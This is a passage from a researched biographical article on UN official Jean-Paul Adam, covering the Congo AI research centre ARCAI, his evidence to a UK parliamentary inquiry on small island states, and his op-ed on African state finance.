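Later evidence supports Owono's warning about announcements. A month after the ceremony, the Journal officiel de la République du Congo (2022) printed a list of official duties that included providing the means to build and run the centre. Officials may have drafted that list before the opening, but later documents also describe a project under construction. In August 2024 the government created an interministerial committee to monitor the project's execution (Journal officiel de la République du Congo, 2024).

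Congo also took until 23 May 2024, more than two years after the centre opened, to pass the law creating it. It approved the centre's statutes on 2 July 2025. These make ARCAI a Congolese public body with its own legal personality. Eight of the nine voting members of its board represent the Congolese state, and UNECA has the ninth seat. Its money is to come from an initial endowment, a state subsidy, outside contributions and gifts, according to the Journal officiel de la République du Congo.

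The statutes also describe a more modest teaching role for ARCAI, which is to run certified professional training and help master's and doctoral students in partnership with universities. Its research subjects include data protection and cybersecurity. Its director general must publish an annual report by 30 June of the following year, which should make its output easier to judge.

According to TechAfrica News' *Congo Showcases Digital Infrastructure Gains and AI Ambitions in Xiamen* (2025), Ibombo told a forum in China in September 2025 about the "creation" of the centre, which now had a Chinese state research academy as a partner and plans for a joint laboratory. A month later, UNECA's *From innovation to impact* (2025) called the centre a "flagship institution" that UNECA supported, but gave no figures for students or research.

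In April 2026 Ibombo was negotiating with Russia over the third and fourth phases of the project. Russia had agreed to finance them by converting debt into development spending through Sberbank, its largest bank, according to TechAfrica News' *Congo and Russia Strengthen Digital and AI Cooperation During High-Level Meeting* (2026). The two sides were still completing the technical and administrative checks needed to release the money. Training programmes and School 21, a digital education scheme, would follow those checks. The centre had joined an international AI alliance, but a three-year plan with a Moscow university had yet to be written.

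Four years after it opened, ARCAI had a campus address, statutes and a growing list of partners. The best evidence of teaching is Seck's statement that online courses had begun. There is no comparable evidence of completed degrees or published research. *AI Research Center, Congo Brazaville*, UNECA's page for the project, lists the official launch as its "key result". UNECA does publish figures for other digital projects, and counts more than 35,000 participants in its coding camps for girls since 2020. Unpublicised work may have gone on at Kintélé, but a centre that had trained thousands of people would have had good reason to mention it.

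### Adam's part, and what he said about AI

It is hard to give Adam much of the credit or blame for this. He represented UNECA at the August 2021 workshop, where he said that AI was a source of technological progress that could have major social and industrial effects. UNECA's account of the opening does not mention him. Makosso thanked Songwe for her leadership in bringing about the project, and Seck explained the courses and equipment to journalists. As director, Adam was responsible for his division's share of the work and may have done much of it privately. But Congo controlled the centre's later development, and Adam left UNECA 11 months before the law that created the centre.

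His longest known public discussion of AI from these years is a CNBC Africa television interview, *How is Artificial Intelligence poised to disrupt Africa?* (2022), broadcast four days after the opening. The text published under the video is a machine-made summary that CNBC Africa warns may be inaccurate. It is reliable enough to show the subjects he covered, but not his wording or emphasis.

According to that summary, Adam treated AI mainly as a tool for African entrepreneurs. Online trade could connect farmers in remote areas with buyers they could not reach before, and businesses could use AI to manage supply chains across the African Continental Free Trade Area, an agreement to lower trade barriers between African countries. He also discussed medical diagnosis. Research centres such as ARCAI would bring scientists together to work on African problems and give young entrepreneurs cheap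 access to the technology.

He had been making these economic arguments since he was foreign minister. He now hoped AI would help keep more value in Africa, as he had once hoped its ports would. The argument depends on cheap internet access and computing power, which Songwe and Seck had both just said Congo lacked.

The summary does not mention any risks, such as lost jobs, surveillance or biased systems. This is weak evidence of Adam's views, because a summary can omit things and the interviewer had asked how AI would transform Africa. His reported remarks at the 2021 workshop were equally general. Seck's plans for ARCAI included legal and ethical questions, so his division was aware of them, but there is no sign that Adam argued about them in public.

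Others also represented UNECA on the related subjects of digital identity and cybersecurity. Songwe attended a cybersecurity summit in Togo in March 2022, where African leaders adopted a declaration against cybercrime, according to UNECA's *In Lomé, leaders commit to tackle cybercrime and enhance digital safety* (2022). Seck was still making the economic case for digital identity after Adam left, in UNECA's *Digital ID to unlock Africa’s economic value if fully implemented, say experts* (2024). When Seck left, UNECA released a farewell video about his part in Africa's digital transformation, listed among the recent videos on UNECA's *ECA’s Jean-Paul Adam sets tone for ARFSD2023*.

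Adam left UNECA in June 2023, just before it took on a larger role in digital diplomacy. On 4 and 5 July, it brought together representatives of 32 African countries in Cape Town to prepare their contribution to the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital policy that also covers AI.

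## Africa policy at UN headquarters since 2023

In mid-2023 Adam moved from UNECA to OSAA, a much smaller organisation at UN headquarters in New York. Cristina Duarte, a former finance minister of Cabo Verde, led the office when he joined. In 2020 she had told UN News that it had a team of 30, and stressed how closely it worked with the Secretary-General, the group of African states at the UN and policymakers at the African Union.

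The *A-Z Site Index* of the UN Office of the Special Adviser on Africa (OSAA) lists four roles for the office: advice, advocacy, coordination and monitoring. At the General Assembly's request, OSAA prepares a yearly report on the obstacles to peace and development in Africa, and other UN bodies contribute through a task force, according to the office's *Sustainable Development to Deliver Sustainable Peace*. Every two years the Secretary-General also reviews progress on the commitments governments have made to Africa's development, most recently in the United Nations' *Biennial report on the review of the implementation of commitments* (2025).

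The UN Economic Commission for Africa (UNECA) both writes reports and runs projects in member countries. In one speech, it thanked Kenya and a Kenyan university for piloting its "Origin" model, which includes plans for a foundry to make custom chips for AI and other fields. OSAA aims its advocacy more at the UN and donors, and Adam works there mainly through reports, meetings and articles.

Adam left UNECA in June 2023, and by 18 July he was speaking in public as OSAA's Director for Policy and Advocacy. Later versions of the title include "Monitoring". The post is graded D-2, the higher of the UN's two director grades.

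The credits of OSAA's 2023 flagship report give some idea of what Adam's job involves. Yohannes-Kassahun, Fliss and colleagues (2023) wrote the report, and a senior economist coordinated their work. Adam had "overall supervision", and Duarte provided the leadership. Adam therefore shares responsibility for what the office publishes, but the ideas are not necessarily his own.

Adam's current superior is Ahunna Eziakonwa of Nigeria, who ran the UN Development Programme's Africa bureau from 2018. Secretary-General António Guterres appointed her in June 2026, and she took office on 1 August. Africa Confidential's *A UN lifer and a political diplomat take top roles* (2026) gives her rank as Assistant Secretary-General, her grade in her previous job. The UN Office of the Special Adviser on Africa lists her one grade higher, as an Under-Secretary-General. On 11 August 2026, it still listed Adam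 as director under her.

### Small islands at Westminster

Adam's longest public statement since the move came within weeks of it and was mostly about islands. On 18 July 2023, he and Emily Wilkinson, a researcher at the London think tank ODI, gave the opening evidence to a House of Commons inquiry into Britain's strategy for small island states. The International Development Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) records their answers.

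Adam again complained that donors ration aid by GDP per head, this time with evidence. He said only six countries had ever "graduated" from the poorest category, and all but Botswana were small island states, because income per head was "the sole metric that matters". His total agrees with the UN's records for least developed countries at the time, but one of the six was Equatorial Guinea, an oil producer mostly on the African mainland.

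He was also wrong about the metric. The UN tests income, health and education, and vulnerability to shocks, and a country can normally leave the list of least developed countries by passing two of the three. An island can therefore graduate while the UN still rates it as highly vulnerable, which supports his complaint better than his own version did.

The British rules were stricter in one respect. Adam told the MPs that most small island states received no bilateral aid from Britain because their incomes were above its cutoff. He thought an exception for them would cost little.

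Adam also described a different kind of debt swap from the one Seychelles had used. A country issues a new bond with a partial guarantee from an outside institution, which lets it borrow more cheaply, and uses the money to pay off expensive debt. He cited Barbados and Belize as recent successes, but said the problem was that each swap was a one-off. He wanted Britain and other donors to make them routinely available to countries before they defaulted, because the existing international process for restructuring debt was "very slow and cumbersome".

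Borrowers benefit from acting early, since a default is expensive and can shut a country out of markets for years. But creditors who expect full payment give only small discounts, as Seychelles had found, so most of the savings would have to come from the guarantee. Adam said swaps would need less money from donors than other kinds of help. That may be true at first, but the guarantor has to pay if the country later defaults.

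He didn't think swaps or private investment could replace aid. He said most climate finance should come as grants, with guarantees kept for projects that could attract investors, such as ports and undersea cables. He praised Britain for loan clauses that let a country pause repayments after a disaster.

Chris Law, a Scottish National Party MP, asked Adam about the loss and damage fund that governments had agreed to create at COP27. Adam was "cautiously optimistic". He wanted fossil fuel companies to pay into it, perhaps through a tax, which he argued would both raise money and speed up the move to cleaner energy. He was clearer about who should pay than he had been the year before. He acknowledged that it would be difficult to involve companies because the talks were between states. Governments launched the fund at COP28 that November with voluntary contributions and no such tax.

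In *Small Island Developing States at existential risk need reliable international partners* (2024), the International Development Committee recommended that loss and damage money should come as grants. Adam's evidence was consistent with this, but Wilkinson had made the case for the loss and damage fund specifically. She told the MPs that rebuilding after a storm produces no profit from which to repay a loan.

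### Reefs, fishers and sea borders

Much of the session was about the sea. Adam explained that Seychelles relies on tourism and fishing, which both depend on coral reefs. Warmer water bleaches the coral, and a reef that bleaches again before it has recovered may die. Visitors who pay a lot to dive stop coming, and coastal fish lose their breeding grounds.

The explanation was sound, but some of the details were questionable. He said the El Niño then forming would be the third since 1997, and he thought the one before that was almost a century earlier. El Niño, a warming of the Pacific that heats other oceans too, occurs every few years, and one of the strongest of the twentieth century was in 1982 and 1983. His main point still holds, because background warming leaves reefs less time to recover between bleachings.

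The policy Adam promoted hardest was the Great Blue Wall, a conservation scheme backed by the UN, the International Union for Conservation of Nature and eight countries in the western Indian Ocean, including Kenya, Tanzania and Mozambique. Members agree to protect 30% of their seas and draw up plans that divide the water between fishing, shipping and conservation. They also restore mangroves, which shelter young fish and reduce the effect of rising seas, and help local fishers process and chill more of their catch so that less is wasted. Adam argued that people will look after a protected area if they can earn a living from it.

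Asked whether governments involved their citizens, Adam said that civil society held half the seats on the board of the Seychelles trust and that most of the swap money reached projects through civil society groups. He also said that Seychellois fishers traditionally leave the "shoemaker fish" alone while it spawns, and that officials had drawn on this knowledge for the national plan for the sea. Arınç Onat Kılıç's account of the blue bond's loans, which local fishers had no part in planning, is less favourable. Both accounts could be accurate, since a government can consult fishers about where they fish and still design a loan scheme without them.

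Adam gave his weakest answer when Richard Bacon, a Conservative MP, asked whether anyone was discussing how to stop a country's maritime zone from shrinking when an island disappears under water. Adam said that to his knowledge nobody had looked at it in detail, and offered to write if he learned more. But the UN's International Law Commission had been studying the question since 2019, and Pacific leaders had declared in 2021 that their zones would not shrink. The gap in his knowledge is surprising because, as foreign minister, he had helped make the case for Seychelles and Mauritius to share a stretch of seabed.

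He did better when Bacon suggested that Britain was using aid to serve its own interests. "It is possible for a national priority to be aligned with a global good," Adam replied. Bacon called it "a neat answer". Adam had taken a similar position as a minister, when he welcomed naval patrols from countries with very different motives.

### From foreign aid to African taxes

At UNECA, Adam had argued mostly about what rich countries owed Africa, while OSAA puts more weight on the money Africa already has. According to Africa Renewal, the 2023 flagship report estimates that the continent loses $88.6 billion a year, or 3.7% of its GDP, to illicit financial flows. These include the proceeds of crime and corruption, and profits that companies shift abroad by misstating the price of what they trade.

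Adam can't take much credit for that emphasis. OSAA had published a report on the "primacy" of domestic revenue during the pandemic, before he arrived. The flagship report also draws on a report the Secretary-General submitted to the Assembly session that opened in September 2023, so much of the work was probably under way when Adam started.

Adam made the argument under his own name in an op-ed, *Putting the African state and its institutions at the centre of development*, which Africa Renewal published on 13 February 2026, as an African Union summit opened in Addis Ababa. The op-ed connected two OSAA reports, one on the causes of conflict and one on finance. Adam wrote that where the state provides few services and little justice, armed groups move in and offer basic services or security of their own. He argued that a government needs money to compete with them, and that to depend less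 on outsiders for that money, it has to tax fairly, spend well and stop funds from leaking away.

He concluded that governments should extend services to neglected regions and make use of traditional authorities and customary courts, provided these respect human rights. He also concluded that donors should work through national systems, because aid that bypasses a ministry can weaken it. He welcomed the African Union's new strategy for raising domestic revenue, which is meant to help close a financing gap of more than $3.3 trillion.

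The central claim is plausible, and the advice to donors is sensible where a ministry is honest but lacks capacity. It is harder to follow where officials steal, which is often why donors bypassed them. A larger state presence is also not always welcome, because soldiers and police who abuse people can drive them towards armed groups. Adam wrote that states must be legitimate and uphold human rights, but he did not say what donors should do when a state is neither legitimate nor lawful.

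His main comparison also needs care. He wrote that Africa loses far more to illicit flows, trade mispricing "and inefficiencies" than it receives in aid. Estimates of hidden money are rough, because researchers often infer it from gaps between different countries' trade records, and some gaps have innocent causes. Inefficiency is a different problem, because the money a government wastes by overpaying for a road may not have left the continent.

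Adam mentioned technology twice, both times briefly. He wrote that it could "change the game" by making revenue cheaper to collect, and that better data could help Africa get a fair share of the income from its resources. He also asked donors to pay for digital tools that make governments more transparent. He did not name a specific technology or mention AI. Tax collection is still a more practical use than most of those he discussed in 2022, because a revenue office can check whether a new system brings in more money than it costs.

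### AI in the office's work

OSAA organises its research under six themes, one of which is science, technology and innovation. The office has written more about digital government, science teaching and patents than about artificial intelligence. Its site index has three titles that mention AI, compared with ten on remittances, the money that migrants send home. The 2023 flagship report has a section on using digital technology to strengthen institutions, according to the French edition of Yohannes-Kassahun and colleagues.

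OSAA's clearest position on AI comes from a two-hour webinar it held on 30 January 2024 with the African Capacity Building Foundation (ACBF), which trains officials and supports public institutions. The United Nations' announcement, *Artificial Intelligence to Turbocharge Action on the SDG Progress in Africa*, set out to recommend uses of AI in farming, health and energy. It also described an "urgent need to regulate the use of AI" in Africa and worldwide, based on human rights, and called for Africa to take an active part in negotiating global rules.

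ACBF's *Artificial Intelligence to Accelerate SDG Progress in Africa* (2024) reports that the discussion covered farm drones, hospital management and new jobs, and included calls for regional and global regulation. Neither text explains which uses of AI the rules should restrict or who would enforce them. Because neither names Adam, the position is best attributed to the office.

Eziakonwa was still at the UN Development Programme, and not yet Adam's superior, when she introduced a debate on AI in September 2025. The UN and the BBC held the debate during the General Assembly. She talked about African talent and an initiative to support start-ups, according to the United Nations' *Africa and Artificial Intelligence*. Her remarks, much like Adam's in 2022, were about economic opportunity.

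The African Union endorsed the main African policy on AI, its *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, in July 2024. The strategy describes AI as a "strategic asset" for Agenda 2063 and predicts that it will create industries and skilled jobs. In 2025 the Union's commission held talks in Addis Ababa on developing and regulating AI, with participants from more than 40 African countries, according to AU-PIDA's *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Africa’s Prosperity and Collaboration*. The "Adam" thanked in the strategy is Lishan Adam, not Jean-Paul Adam, who has made no known public statement on AI safety, risk or regulation.
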